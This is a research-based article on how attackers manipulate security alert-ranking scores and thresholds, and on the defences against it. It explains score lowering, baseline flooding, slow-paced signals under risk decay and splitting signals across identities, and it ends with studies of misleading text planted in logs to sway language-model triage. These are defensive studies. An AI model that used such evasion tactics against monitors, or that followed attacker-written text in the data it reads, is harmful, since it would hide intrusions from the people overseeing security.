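# Manipulation of alert-ranking scores and thresholds, and the defences against it

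## Alert scores, thresholds and limited human attention

Alert triage means deciding which of an organisation's automatic warnings deserve a person's time. Companies run software that monitors networks, computers and accounts for signs of intrusion, and banks monitor payments for fraud in much the same way. These detectors produce an alert when they find something that may be wrong. Most alerts are false positives, with no real attack or crime behind them. Because there are more alerts than staff can read, many organisations use a triage model to score how much attention each one deserves. Staff handle the alerts that score above a threshold and leave the rest. An attacker who cannot avoid setting off a detector may therefore still go unnoticed if the alert scores below the threshold.

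### From detector to analyst

When an unfamiliar program starts on a company laptop and matches a detection rule, it triggers an alert that records the time, rule name, machine, user and details such as the program's file path. A central log system collects this alert and those from every other detector for the security operations centre, the team that reviews them.

*Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) describes a common scoring method that starts from the rule's severity and can raise the score when the machine matters more to the business. Neighbouring alerts also affect the score. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outbound traffic may each be too trivial to review, but all three on one machine within a day suggest malware.

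Other systems score by rarity. Microsoft's Defender product ranks incidents, which are groups of related alerts, for tens of thousands of customer organisations. Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim (2026), in *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale*, set out the formula. The system breaks each incident into components, such as the detector, the severity and the attack technique, and adds up their contributions:

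score = Σ rarity(c) × frequency(c), with rarity(c) = log((N + 1) / (n_c + 1))

Here N is the number of incidents in the past 30 days, and n_c is the number of those that contained component c. The frequency term flattens out, so each repeat of a component adds less to the score than the one before. A component found in every past incident adds nothing. Microsoft's security researchers can also multiply each component's rarity by a factor between 0.1 and 2, mostly to reduce the weight of rare but uninteresting components.

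An analyst who opens the alert then either dismisses it or escalates it for a fuller investigation. This first decision is often final. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) note in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that an alert dismissed at this stage may get no further review.

### Three ways to draw the line

The simplest threshold is a fixed score, with every alert above it sent to a person. Whether an alert is reviewed then depends only on its own score, and the workload varies from day to day. Uetz and colleagues argue that thresholds set by hand usually produce too many alerts or too few.

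They prefer to let analysts read down the ranked list until time runs out, which amounts to reading the top K alerts of the day, where K is however many the staff can manage. The workload now stays constant, but the cutoff score changes from day to day. An alert ranked 150th on Monday may rank 250th on Tuesday with the same score, because more alerts score above it.

Under automatic closing, a model removes alerts from the queue without anyone reading them. *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025) describes one such system, AACT, which learns from analysts' past decisions and dismisses alerts that look clearly benign. Language models can do the same job by reading the evidence and returning a verdict. In *REFINE*, Chen, Long and Wang (2026) tested such a system on four kinds of alert from a large company's operations centre. They accepted a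 set of instructions only if the model using it missed no threats among 100 past alerts of that kind; otherwise, the alerts went to people. On 150 later alerts of each kind, the system caught every threat for three kinds but only 81% for the fourth. One of the four test sets contained only five threats, so catching them all would be weak evidence that the system is reliable.

Chen and colleagues put the safety condition first because one error does much more harm than the other. A false positive left open just stays in the queue, while a wrongly closed alert may leave an intruder active. A formula for the threshold can take the harm from each error as an input. Many systems add a confidence gate, a rule that accepts the model's answer when its stated confidence is high and otherwise sends the alert to a person.

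Security teams are using AI tools cautiously. SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026) found that 79% of security operations centres used AI or machine learning, but only 36% had built it into a defined workflow. Maundrill's *AI Threats and Alert Fatigue Challenge Cybersecurity Teams* (2026) reports that 8% of 168 security leaders would trust AI to make security decisions without human approval.

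### The base-rate problem

Suppose an organisation receives 10,000 alerts a day, 20 of them genuine, and its staff can read 200 a day (its alert budget). At the chosen threshold, the triage model passes 80% of the genuine alerts and 1.8% of the others.

| | Sent to analysts | Left unread | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine alerts | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| False positives | about 180 | about 9,800 | 9,980 |
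| All alerts | about 196 | about 9,804 | 10,000 |

The model is useful because analysts who read 200 alerts a day at random would find only 0.4 genuine ones on average. With the model's ranking, they find 16. Even so, only 8% of the alerts they read are genuine, and four genuine alerts a day go unread. Lowering the threshold would soon produce more alerts than the analysts can read. If catching two more genuine alerts meant passing 3% of the false positives instead of 1.8%, the queue would grow to about 317.

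The difficulty comes from the rarity of attacks, and Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked out what it means for detectors. By Bayes' theorem, the share of passed alerts that are genuine is

P(genuine | passed) = P(genuine) × P(passed | genuine) / P(passed)

In the example, that gives 0.002 × 0.8 / (0.002 × 0.8 + 0.998 × 0.018), or about 0.08. False positives make up most of the denominator because there are 499 benign events for every malicious one.

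Axelsson imagined a small computer installation with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each touching ten records. If a detector flagged all 20 of those records and one in 100,000 harmless ones, two-thirds of its alarms would be correct. Cutting its detection rate from 100% to 70% would lower that share only to 58%. Raising the false alarm rate to one in 1,000 would lower the share to about 2%, even with perfect detection. Axelsson therefore concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor. No experiments on security staff existed at the time, but studies of power stations and other plants suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half its warnings are false.

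The example's figure of twenty genuine alerts in 10,000 may be too high. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined 115 million network alerts from a US supercomputing centre, which received between 24,000 and 134,000 a day. They could tie about 0.01% to true attacks, or one in 10,000, but they counted only successful compromises. At least 27% of the alerts came from attacks that failed, and another 49% were correct matches on activity that had a legitimate explanation.

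One intrusion from the same centre shows why alerts and attacks must be counted separately. In November 2021 an attacker got into a server through a misconfigured database, downloaded three files and used the server to scan other machines and guess their passwords. The network monitor raised 1,101 alerts about the scans, login attempts and invalid certificates, but none about the download. An attack case is one attack with all its events and alerts, so this intrusion counts as a single case. A case is missed only when none of its alerts reaches a person.

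### How much goes unread

Alert fatigue is the decline in attention caused by too many alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) defines it as setting in when at least one of three quantities exceeds what the organisation can tolerate: the share of alerts that nobody decides on, the false positive rate, or the drop in analysts' accuracy over a shift.

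In three recent surveys, the share of alerts that went uninvestigated ranged from 28% to 63%. The Ponemon Institute found an average of 4,330 alerts a day, with seven staff to manage them and 37% investigated, according to TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026). A survey of 250 professionals in Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) found that 28% of alerts went uninvestigated, and 60% of respondents said that such an alert had later become a material incident. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which nearly half of all alerts went uninvestigated. In Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Extent to Which Cybersecurity Teams Are Drowning in Alerts* (2025), two-thirds of teams received more than 2,000 alerts a day, and teams spent 14.1 hours a week on false positives.

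Companies that sell security products paid for most of this work, and the respondents evidently do not all mean the same thing by "investigate". Seven people covering 37% of 4,330 alerts handle about 230 each, which leaves roughly two minutes per alert in an eight-hour day, whereas respondents in Expert Insights' article reported an average of 75 minutes per investigation. The 200 alerts of the running example would occupy about four analysts at ten minutes per alert and 31 at 75 minutes.

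Alert volumes vary just as widely. Moran (2026), in *Risk-Averse Alert Prioritization for IDS Using Subnormal Gaussian Fuzzy Models*, cites surveys in which a typical enterprise gets 10,000 or more alerts a day, over half of them false positives. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) gives a median of about 100 and puts the largest environments near 1,000. The example therefore describes a large organisation, or one with noisy detectors.

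### Recall within budget

A detector's accuracy means little without a limit on how many false positives the staff can handle. Recall within budget measures detection under such a limit. With alerts sorted from highest to lowest score, it is the share of attack cases that have at least one alert above the point where false positives exceed the daily budget. In the running example, if each genuine alert belonged to a different attack, recall within a budget of 180 false positives a day would be 80%.

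The alarm budget has to be a daily number, because the same false positive rate can produce very different workloads. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026), a study of industrial plants, calculates the workload for a detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day. A false positive rate of 0.1% produces about three false alarms a day, and a rate of 1% produces about 29. A detector that made one decision an hour would raise far fewer at either rate.

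Canale's *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (November 2026) uses the measure throughout a simulation study. The simulated company is modelled on what Google has published about its infrastructure, with 200 people, 343 devices, 166 machines and 35 kinds of log that record about 415,000 events a day. Canale wrote 26 types of attack, from stolen accounts and insiders who abuse emergency access to malicious code inside running services. The simulator also injects harmless activity that resembles these attacks, such as night-time backups and engineers responding to an outage. The core results average ten runs of 36 hours, each with its own random seed, which changes the people, the machines and the placement of the attacks. The first 12 hours of each run serve only to let the detectors learn.

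| Method | False positives a day | Attacks found | Found within ten false positives a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 4,640 | 73% | 0% |
| Behaviour baselines | 317 | 56% | 7% |
| Plain fusion | 290 | 62% | 10% |
| Rarity-weighted fusion | 30 | 62% | 49% |
| Tuned graph fusion | 19 | 71% | 71% |

Signatures compare each event with a list of 29 known bad patterns. They find the most attacks overall but are useless on a budget of ten and reach only 1% on a budget of 100. The second method learns a baseline of normal activity and flags departures from it. Fusion combines the weak signals about one person or machine into a risk r. Each new signal of weight w raises the risk to 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w), so two signals of weight 0.5 give a risk of 0.75. The rarity-weighted version sets w = s / (1 + f/10), where s is the signal's score and f is the number of times a day its rule fires. The score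 is halved if the rule fires ten times a day and divided by 100 if it fires 990 times. This discount alone cuts false positives from 290 to 30 a day at nearly the same overall recall. Graph fusion also passes some risk between linked people and machines, and its tuned version uses rules with exceptions for known harmless activity.

The simulation makes the defences look better than they would in practice in several ways. Every system keeps complete logs, and the tables that link devices to people have no gaps unless Canale removes entries. Attacks are far more common than in real life, at about 35 cases a day for 200 people. The simulated staff behave too much alike, although the ranking of the methods held when Canale varied their behaviour. For the ten-a-day figures, each method's cut-off was also chosen with knowledge of which alerts were attacks, which no real team has.

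Results were worse in other tests. With ten times the people and traffic, one tuned pipeline fell from 62% to 32% within the budget. On ten attack types written after the rules were tuned, the overall recall of tuned graph fusion dropped from 97% to 30%. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where testers had played the intruder, Canale's pipelines produced only one useful alert within 100 false positives a day. The comparison between methods is therefore more reliable than any of the percentages.

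### What the attacker can move

An attacker whose activity sets off a detector wants the alert to be among the 9,804 that nobody reads. This requires only some influence over what the triage system receives or some knowledge of how it ranks alerts, not access to the system itself.

One way an attacker can get an alert below the threshold is to lower its score by changing the evidence in it. Some of that evidence is in fields the attacker writes, such as a file path or a web address. In the example, one of the 16 genuine alerts above the threshold would drop below it, and the rest of the queue would not change.

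An attacker can also change the baseline before the attack. If a type of activity becomes common, a system that rewards rarity will score it lower, even though the alert contains the same evidence. Under Canale's formula, a signal keeps 91% of its score if its rule fires once a day, but only 9% if it fires 100 times a day. Axelsson warned in 2000 that an intruder might teach a detector to accept illegitimate activity as normal. Freitas and colleagues list the same danger for Microsoft's ranking, where someone could flood the 30-day history with a chosen component, so they monitor component frequencies.

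An attacker can bury a genuine alert without changing its score by filling the queue with alerts that rank higher. If staff read only the top 200, an alert in 150th place goes unread once 51 new ones outrank it. A fixed threshold does not prevent this, because more alerts can exceed it than staff have time to read.

Finally, an attacker can choose an attack whose alerts already rank low. The attacker only needs to know, or make a good guess at, which alerts the organisation usually leaves for last, and does not have to manipulate the model or its data.

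All four routes begin after a detector has raised an alert. Avoiding detection altogether is a separate and common problem. Of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues could compare with network alerts, 4 had raised none. Changing the ranking cannot recover an alert that was never raised, so that problem has to be fixed in the detectors.

The four unread genuine alerts in the example result from ordinary model error, which needs no adversary and misses 20% of genuine alerts on average. For an attacker who can shape the alert or choose the attack, the miss rate could approach 100% while the overall rate barely changed. In either case, nobody opens a genuine alert, and the organisation will learn of it only from the damage or from a sample of the unread alerts.

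## Lowering the score of a genuine alert

A triage model computes each score from the evidence in the alert, and the attacker wrote part of that evidence. Let a stand for the inputs the attacker controls and b for the rest. When a bank scores a loan application, a might hold the stated income and the purpose of the loan, while b holds the applicant's record at a credit bureau. The score is then f(a, b), and the alert's margin is its score minus the threshold t:

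margin = f(a, b) − t

The attacker cannot touch b but can replace a with some other a′, provided the attack still works afterwards. The alert falls below the threshold when the drop in the score exceeds the margin:

f(a, b) − f(a′, b) > f(a, b) − t

An alert that scores 0.95 against a threshold of 0.60 has a margin of 0.35, so it can stay above the threshold despite a good deal of tampering. An alert that scores 0.62 has a margin of 0.02, and a different folder in a file path might be enough to push it below. Nobody reads an alert that falls below the threshold, however narrowly it misses. A model's average accuracy is a poor measure of this risk, because ordinary test data don't include attempts to change a score.

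### Small changes and known thresholds

Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021) measured such drops in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*. They trained a fraud-scoring model on a public set of 1,000 German loan applications, treating the 300 rejected ones as fraud, and set the threshold at 0.192. One application scored 0.275. Changing a single field, the status of the applicant's checking account, cut the score to 0.127, a drop of 0.148 and nearly twice the 0.083 the attacker needed.

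Fraud is usually rare in training data, so models give low scores even to real fraud, and the threshold has to be low to catch it. In the validation data, the model's threshold of 0.192 caught 95% of the risky applications, while a threshold of 0.5 would have caught only 38%. The attack software that Cartella and colleagues started from used a threshold of 0.5 and stopped altering an application as soon as its score fell below that. None of the altered applications got through. Once the researchers supplied the true threshold, all three attack methods they tried succeeded every time. The success rate stayed at 100% when they locked four of the 20 fields, including age and credit history, and allowed only realistic values in the others.

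Keeping the threshold secret therefore gives only a little protection. An attacker can aim for a score well below any plausible threshold, which Cartella and colleagues proposed as their next step, or watch which attempts go through. Aiming lower may require changing more fields, and each extra change could make the fraud fail or draw a reviewer's attention.

The same team also tested a fraud system in commercial use. They used a stand-in model to alter 44 fraudulent transactions, then submitted them. The real system scored 35 of them lower than the originals, but it accepted only 6 without a human check because most of the reductions were too small. The sample is small, and the company kept all other details confidential.

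Newer work suggests that testers can easily underestimate how exposed a model is. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) attacked neural networks trained on public financial datasets, including a large set of loans from the Lending Club platform. In one test, they let the attack change any field and then discarded records that made no sense, such as a loan whose instalments did not match its amount and interest rate. This left an average of 3.7 valid records that changed the model's decision, which would make the model look almost immune. When the attack followed those rules from the start and changed only fields a borrower could influence, the average was 2,832.3. Both tests allowed changes of the same small size, about a tenth of a standard deviation for a numerical field.

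### Risk that accumulates and fades

Many systems score a person or a machine over time instead of a single event, and an attacker can keep that score down by spreading the events out. The fusion methods in Canale's simulation work this way. Under their rule for combining signals, known as noisy-OR, each signal of weight w closes a fraction w of the gap between the current risk r and 1. Starting from zero, n signals of equal weight give

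r = 1 − (1 − w)ⁿ

Canale's system raises an alert once the risk reaches 0.7, if two signals corroborate each other or one of them has a weight of at least 0.5. Three signals of weight 0.3 bring the risk to 0.66, and a fourth brings it to 0.76. An intruder whose attack has four steps that each produce such a signal can therefore avoid an alert by skipping one of them.

Accumulation still catches much that other methods miss. Canale planted bundles of three faint anomalies, a few hours apart, on the same person or service. Fusion that discounts frequent signals detected 70% of the bundles, compared with 25% for signatures, which evaluate each event alone.

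The risk also has to fade, or harmless oddities would eventually push everyone over the threshold. In Canale's default setting, it halves every six hours. If an intruder causes one signal of weight 0.3 every six hours, the risk after each signal is 0.30, then 0.41, then 0.44. It levels off near 0.46, where each new signal adds back the half that faded since the last one, so the intruder can continue at that pace indefinitely.

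A longer half-life makes slow attacks add up. If h is the half-life and T the time between signals, the risk levels off at

r = w / (1 − (1 − w) × 2^(−T/h))

The middle two columns of the table follow from this formula with w = 0.3. The last comes from the simulation.

| Half-life | Risk with one signal every six hours | Gap between signals that keeps the risk below 0.7 | False positives a day |
|---|---|---|---|
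| 1 hour | 0.30 | about 18 minutes | 9.7 |
| 6 hours | 0.46 | about 1 hour 45 minutes | about 30 |
| 24 hours | 0.73 | just over 7 hours | 120 |

(Canale averaged ten runs for the six-hour figure and three for the others.)

With a half-life of 24 hours, the intruder who causes a signal every six hours crosses the threshold at the seventh signal, but can stay hidden again by slowing to about one every seven hours. The necessary wait between signals grows in proportion to the half-life, which may not deter a patient intruder. Each extension of the half-life also produces more false positives, and the share of attacks found within ten false positives a day fell from 56% at one hour to 33% at 24 hours. Canale recommends keeping the half-life short and leaving slow attacks to a separate detector with a longer horizon. That detector would also need a share of the alert budget.

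An intruder can also spread signals over several identities. Four signals of weight 0.3 on one person give a risk of 0.76, but two on the person's account and two on the laptop give only 0.51 each if the system does not know that the two belong together. Canale's graph fusion passes 40% of a signal's weight to linked people and machines, which would raise both to 0.62, still short of an alert. Among attacks that touched more than one layer of the company's systems, the links raised recall within ten false positives a day from 62% to 81%. However, at the methods' normal settings, they also raised false positives from 11 to 19 a day. The links also depend on complete records of who uses which device.

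### Inflating a public risk score

Some scores depend partly on evidence that anyone can create. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a known software flaw, and companies use it to decide which flaws to fix first. It ranks flaws instead of alerts, but the problem is similar. Its 1,477 inputs include the number of times a flaw is mentioned on social media and whether anyone has published code that exploits it.

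In *Exploiting Trusted Systems*, Ikar (2024), a data scientist at the security company Morphisec, tried to influence the EPSS score of a flaw from 2017 that had few mentions and no exploit code on GitHub. After Ikar added generated posts about the flaw and a public repository that was labelled as an exploit but held only an empty file, its score rose from 0.1 to 0.14, moving it from the 41st percentile to the 51st. Ikar presents the scores as probabilities, but they are probably percentages (0.1% and 0.14%), because EPSS gives most flaws a score far below 10%.

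The score only moved upwards. An attacker could raise a harmless flaw's score to waste a security team's time or to push the flaw ahead of more serious ones in the repair queue. Hiding a dangerous flaw through the same two inputs would be much harder, because the attacker would have to remove other people's posts and code. The test was also a single trial without a comparison. Ikar concedes that something else could have caused the change, though the score had moved only once before, more than a year earlier.

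FIRST, the association of incident response teams that publishes EPSS, does not appear to have replied in public. Jacobs (2025), in *Introducing EPSS Version 4*, announced a new version three months after the demonstration. According to Empirical Security's *EPSS Models*, the company generates the scores FIRST serves and has since moved to version 5. Its *EPSS V5 Is Here* describes a better classifier for published exploit code, one of the two inputs Ikar inflated. The model's performance rose from 0.514 to 0.633, on a scale where random guessing would get about 0.025 and a perfect model 1. That figure measures how well the model ranks flaws that attackers exploited. Version 5 may also be harder to fool with an empty repository, but only a test with planted evidence would settle that. Ikar's own advice was to investigate sudden changes in a score and not to rely on EPSS alone.

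### Monotonic models

Attackers usually find it easier to add evidence than to remove it. A malicious program needs its malicious code, but an attacker can surround that code with any amount of harmless material. In a model that adds up the evidence, harmless material can carry negative weight. Suppose the suspicious parts of a file add 4 points, each harmless part subtracts 0.5, and the alert threshold is 1. Seven harmless additions bring the score down to 0.5, although every suspicious part is still there. More than twenty years ago, researchers showed that a few words typical of legitimate mail could get spam past a filter, as Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) recount in *More Is Never Less*.

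A monotonic model prevents an attacker from lowering an alert's score by adding to its inputs. If no input in x′ is lower than the same input in x, then f(x) ≤ f(x′). An alert above the threshold therefore stays above it, however small its margin, if the attacker can only add.

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, built such a model using more than a million programs. They first checked in which direction an attacker could easily change each of 13 categories of input from an earlier detector. They kept imported library functions, because malware can easily import functions it never uses but cannot easily do without those it needs. They dropped the internet addresses a program contacts, since an attacker can change them at will. In the end they kept all or part of eight categories. The finished model caught 62%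 of malware at a false positive rate of 1%, a drop of about 13% from an ordinary classifier that used all the inputs. In the running example, a similar drop would leave two or three more genuine alerts unread every day.

Microsoft added monotonic models to its Defender antivirus in late 2018. As expected, the monotonic models caught less malware overall than the ordinary ones, so the company ran both and combined the results. On an average of 200,000 devices a month, one monotonic model blocked malware that nothing else had stopped. A security team could combine triage models in the same way and read any alert that either model scores highly, but the extra alerts would take up some of the team's limited reviewing time.

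Herzog and colleagues measured both the protection monotonic detectors give and its drawbacks, using a public dataset of 224,965 Android apps from Google's store. They simulated attackers who could add up to 100 pieces of harmless code to a malicious app, a limit they deliberately set high. An attacker who saw only the detector's verdicts and added code at random got, on average, 62% of detected malware past the ordinary detectors. An attacker with full knowledge of the model got 96% past them. None of the five attacks got past a monotonic detector.

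Herzog and colleagues found that the monotonic detectors had lower F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, when nobody was attacking. Their design, MalSets, keeps the strongest value of each kind of evidence instead of adding the values up, so harmless content cannot dilute the evidence. Its F1 score was 38.4, 20% lower than the 48.1 for the same design without the monotonic constraint. Three older designs lost between 23% and 65% of their F1 scores when the researchers made them monotonic.

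Whether the protection is worth the lost accuracy depends on how often attackers manipulate scores. Herzog and colleagues also tested detectors that learned from 400 newly labelled apps a month while an attacker altered every malicious app. The unconstrained version of their design adapted fairly well. Its F1 score fell to 36.7, just below that of MalSets, and about a quarter of the malware it would otherwise have caught still got through. The score fell further, to 30.3, when the attacker also avoided the uncertain cases that analysts were likely to label. An organisation that expects only occasional manipulation might reasonably prefer the more accurate model, with a monotonic one as a second check.

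The main drawback of a strictly monotonic model for alert triage is that it cannot take reassuring evidence into account. Unusual database reads at two in the morning look less worrying if they match a scheduled backup, and a model that cannot lower the score for that reason will send more false positives to staff. The constraint also does not stop an attacker who can remove suspicious content or tamper with the training data.

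The noisy-OR rule is monotonic if its weights are fixed, meaning that another signal never lowers the risk. Many systems lose this property by discounting frequent signals, which lets an attacker reduce a rule's weight by triggering it more often.

### Inputs the attacker cannot write

Evidence that lowers an alert's score does less harm when the attacker cannot reach its source. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) sets out two ways to build a robust detector. The designer can use any kind of model if all its inputs are hard for the attacker to modify, or a monotonic model if the attacker can only increase its inputs. The two approaches are closely related, because any robust classifier can be rewritten as a monotonic model applied to suitably processed inputs.

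A triage model could combine them. It might let the backup schedule lower a score if only administrators can edit that schedule, but let a process name that resembles a backup tool only raise it. The designer then has to decide who can write to each field.

That decision can go wrong. Incer and colleagues kept digital signatures among their inputs because they expected malware authors to struggle to get a trusted body to sign their programs. Microsoft soon described several malware families with valid signatures. In many cases, the attackers had obtained the certificates by posing as real companies. LockerGoga, ransomware that encrypted industrial firms' data in early 2019, was also signed. A valid signature is hard for an attacker to get, but a valuable target may justify the effort.

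Protecting a few fields may also achieve little if the attacker can still change the ones that most affect the score. Cartella and colleagues locked four fields, and no attack failed as a result. Zeng and colleagues assumed that a fraudster could not change credit bureau records, internal risk scores or account history. This restriction suppressed the attacks on a public dataset of online payments, but thousands still succeeded on the Lending Club loans. The result depends on how much the protected fields contribute to the score, which a designer can measure before deployment by computing the largest drop in score that changes to the remaining fields can produce. Leaving out every field an attacker can write would be safer but would often discard the best evidence, since a command line or a payment's destination can reveal an attack.

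### Training against manipulation

A team that has to keep writable inputs can train the model on altered fraudulent records, still labelled as fraud, so that it learns to keep their scores high (adversarial training). This worked best of the defences that Zeng and colleagues tested. Clipping extreme values was unreliable, perhaps because it changes only values more than three standard deviations from the average and the attacks needed much smaller shifts.

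It is hard to know which manipulations to train on. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) compares three kinds of model on Lending Club data, from logistic regression to a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. Adversarial training made the models substantially more robust when the test attack came from the same family as the training attacks. Real fraudsters have no reason to keep to that family, so these results are probably close to the best a bank can expect.

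Some systems have no single threshold. Instead, they learn a rule that assigns each case to whoever is likely to handle it best, whether that is a model or one of several specialists. Researchers call this learning to defer. The rule gives every possible handler j a score r(x, j) for case x and picks the highest. With one person and one automatic system to choose from, the margin becomes

r(x, person) − r(x, automatic system)

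and an attacker who turns it negative keeps the case away from the person.

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, describe two attacks on such rules. An untargeted attack sends a case to any handler worse than the best one, while a targeted attack sends it to a handler the attacker chooses. Their example is a specialist paid per case who has an accomplice steer extra cases their way. In a security team, the obvious target would be the system that closes alerts automatically, but an attacker might also send one analyst so many cases that the important ones have to wait. Making each handler more robust does not solve the problem, because the attack changes who receives the case.

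Their defence, SARD, trains the assignment rule against the worst version of each case that an attacker could produce within a fixed distance γ of the original. Montreuil and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, minimising SARD's training objective leads to the best possible assignment rule against such changes. In experiments on classification, regression and combined tasks, SARD performed well against both attacks.

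How much this would help with alerts depends on γ. The guarantee suits inputs that an attacker can change only slightly, such as the brightness of pixels in a medical scan. Alert fields are often categories or free text, and an attacker can freely replace an entire file path. A radius large enough to cover such a replacement might leave the rule unable to tell many ordinary cases apart.

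## Language models that triage text the attacker wrote

A scoring formula uses only the features of a file path or web address that its designers chose, whereas a language model reads the text itself and interprets it in context. For example, it can classify an engineer's use of emergency access at night as reasonable during an outage. But an attacker who writes part of the evidence can supply a false explanation, which the model may treat as true.

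### From alert to verdict

In Canale's simulation, the model receives the alert, which includes the person or machine involved, the accumulated risk and the rule that fired. It also gets up to 25 of the events behind the alert and background from company records, such as a person's role, usual working hours and on-call status. The instructions list harmless activities that often look suspicious and tell the model to treat every field as untrusted data.

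The model returns a verdict (malicious, benign or needs review), a confidence between 0 and 1, the events it relied on and a short summary. An ordinary program then applies the closing rule. The simplest version closes the alert if the verdict is benign and the confidence is at least 0.7, and otherwise sends it to an analyst.

Other triage systems use different outputs and thresholds. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage*, trained models to return a risk level with three to five short reasons. The Hacker News' *AI Decision Models and Their Impact on AI SOC Platforms* (2026) describes a rule that closes an alert if the model's estimated probability that it is benign is above 0.97, escalates it if that probability is below 0.6, and leaves anything in between to an analyst.

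Any such rule depends on the information the model is given. When Canale removed the company records, the share of attacks that survived triage by the smaller of two models fell from 30% to 21%. According to The Hacker News, the security vendor Intezer scanned machines' memory after 82,000 alerts and found about 2,600 machines with an active infection. On 51% of those, security software had already reported the threat as dealt with. A model given only that report could reasonably have closed the alert.

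### Evidence written by the attacker

Security logs give attackers a direct way to put misleading text in front of a language model, because the logs record what outsiders send. A web server records the address each visitor requests, and a login system records the usernames people try. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, point out that a single request can therefore carry both the attack and the text meant to hide it. The attacker needs no account and no access to the logging system.

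An attacker may have aims other than hiding an attack. *Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's poster at the DEF CON security conference, also lists prompting decoy investigations, preventing the model from reaching any conclusion, and misusing the model's own tools. A rule that closes an alert only when the model returns a valid benign verdict deals with the failure to reach a conclusion, because an alert without a usable answer goes to a person.

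### Attacks lost through ordinary error

Language models close many genuine alerts even when nobody is trying to mislead them. Canale passed the output of rarity-weighted fusion to two Google models, the small Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and the stronger Gemini 4. Over a day and a half, fusion had detected 39 of 73 simulated attack cases and raised 49 false positives. The events shown to the model included at least one from an attack in 59 of fusion's alerts.

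| Triage method | False positives a day | Attack alerts closed | Attack cases lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 32.7 | none | none |
| Flash-lite | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 |
| Flash-lite with limits on closing | 7.3 | 17 of 59 | 11 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 |
| Gemini 4, with rare severe signals bypassing it | 2.0 | 22 of 59 | 9 of 39 |

(A tenth of the attacker-written fields contained crude instructions to the model, but a separate test found that such text, scattered in this way, caused no closures.)

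Both models closed about 90% of the false positives, but they also removed between 31% and 44% of the detected attacks from the analysts' queue, which a team that looked only at the closure rate would miss. If Gemini 4 did the same in the running example, analysts would receive about 29 alerts a day instead of 196, but the number of unread genuine alerts would rise from four to about nine.

An evaluation needs to count lost cases as well as closed attack alerts, because a case is lost only when all its alerts are closed. Letting severe signals bypass Gemini 4 raised closed attack alerts from 21 to 22, but lost cases fell from 12 to 9. If a model closed each attack alert independently with probability q, it would lose a case with k alerts with probability qᵏ. At q = 0.36, roughly Gemini 4's rate, it would lose 36% of cases with one alert and 5% of cases with three. Real closures are not independent,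 because alerts about the same attack share much of their evidence, but extra alerts still help.

The model's benefit also depends on the alert budget. With a budget of ten false positives a day, fusion alone would have found 41% of the attacks. With Gemini 4 triaging the alerts, it found 37%, at 3.3 false positives a day. A team that could handle ten would have found slightly more attacks by raising the threshold instead of using the model, at least with the ideal cut-off.

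The models made these errors because they misjudged relevant evidence, not because they invented any. Neither model cited an event that was missing from the alert, and 56% to 68% of the events they cited for real attacks belonged to the attack.

### The effect of misleading text

Pandey and Bhujang added misleading text to synthetic records of attacks and gave them to gpt-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. The model had to classify each record, summarise it or recommend a response. They counted the manipulation as successful if the model's answer dismissed the attack, left it out or played it down.

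| Defence | Average success of misleading text |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 26.6% |
| Fields tagged as untrusted data | 17.3% |
| Tags and a keyword filter | 13.2% |
| Tags and a fixed set of answers | 11.8% |

Results varied widely around these averages, from kinds of text that never worked to one that corrupted 96% of summaries under the plain prompt. Summarising was the most vulnerable task under every defence. Corrupted summaries usually omitted or softened the attack without calling it benign, so software that searched for benign labels would have missed nearly all of them. It is safer to base the decision to close an alert on a verdict from a fixed list than on free text.

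Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, report much higher success rates. They tested three commercial models on 12,847 log entries, a fifth of them manipulated, and the attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average. Combining input filters, stronger instructions and checks on the output cut successful attacks by 90.4%, to a success rate of 8.4%. Misleading text spread over several entries still worked 76.4% of the time against filters that check each entry separately, so a filter needs to check the model's whole input. Their attacks also aimed to raise false alarms and extract information, so the averages are not directly comparable with Pandey and Bhujang's. In both studies, some attacks got through every defence.

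Canale found that direct instructions to the model had almost no effect. When every field the attacker could write contained such instructions, flash-lite closed one case because of them and kept three that it would otherwise have closed. Gemini 4 closed none and sometimes judged the altered cases more harshly. Pandey and Bhujang likewise found that instructions to ignore the prompt never changed a classification. Their simulated model, based on earlier research, had predicted that such instructions would succeed 92% of the time under a plain prompt, so a security team needs to test the model it actually uses.

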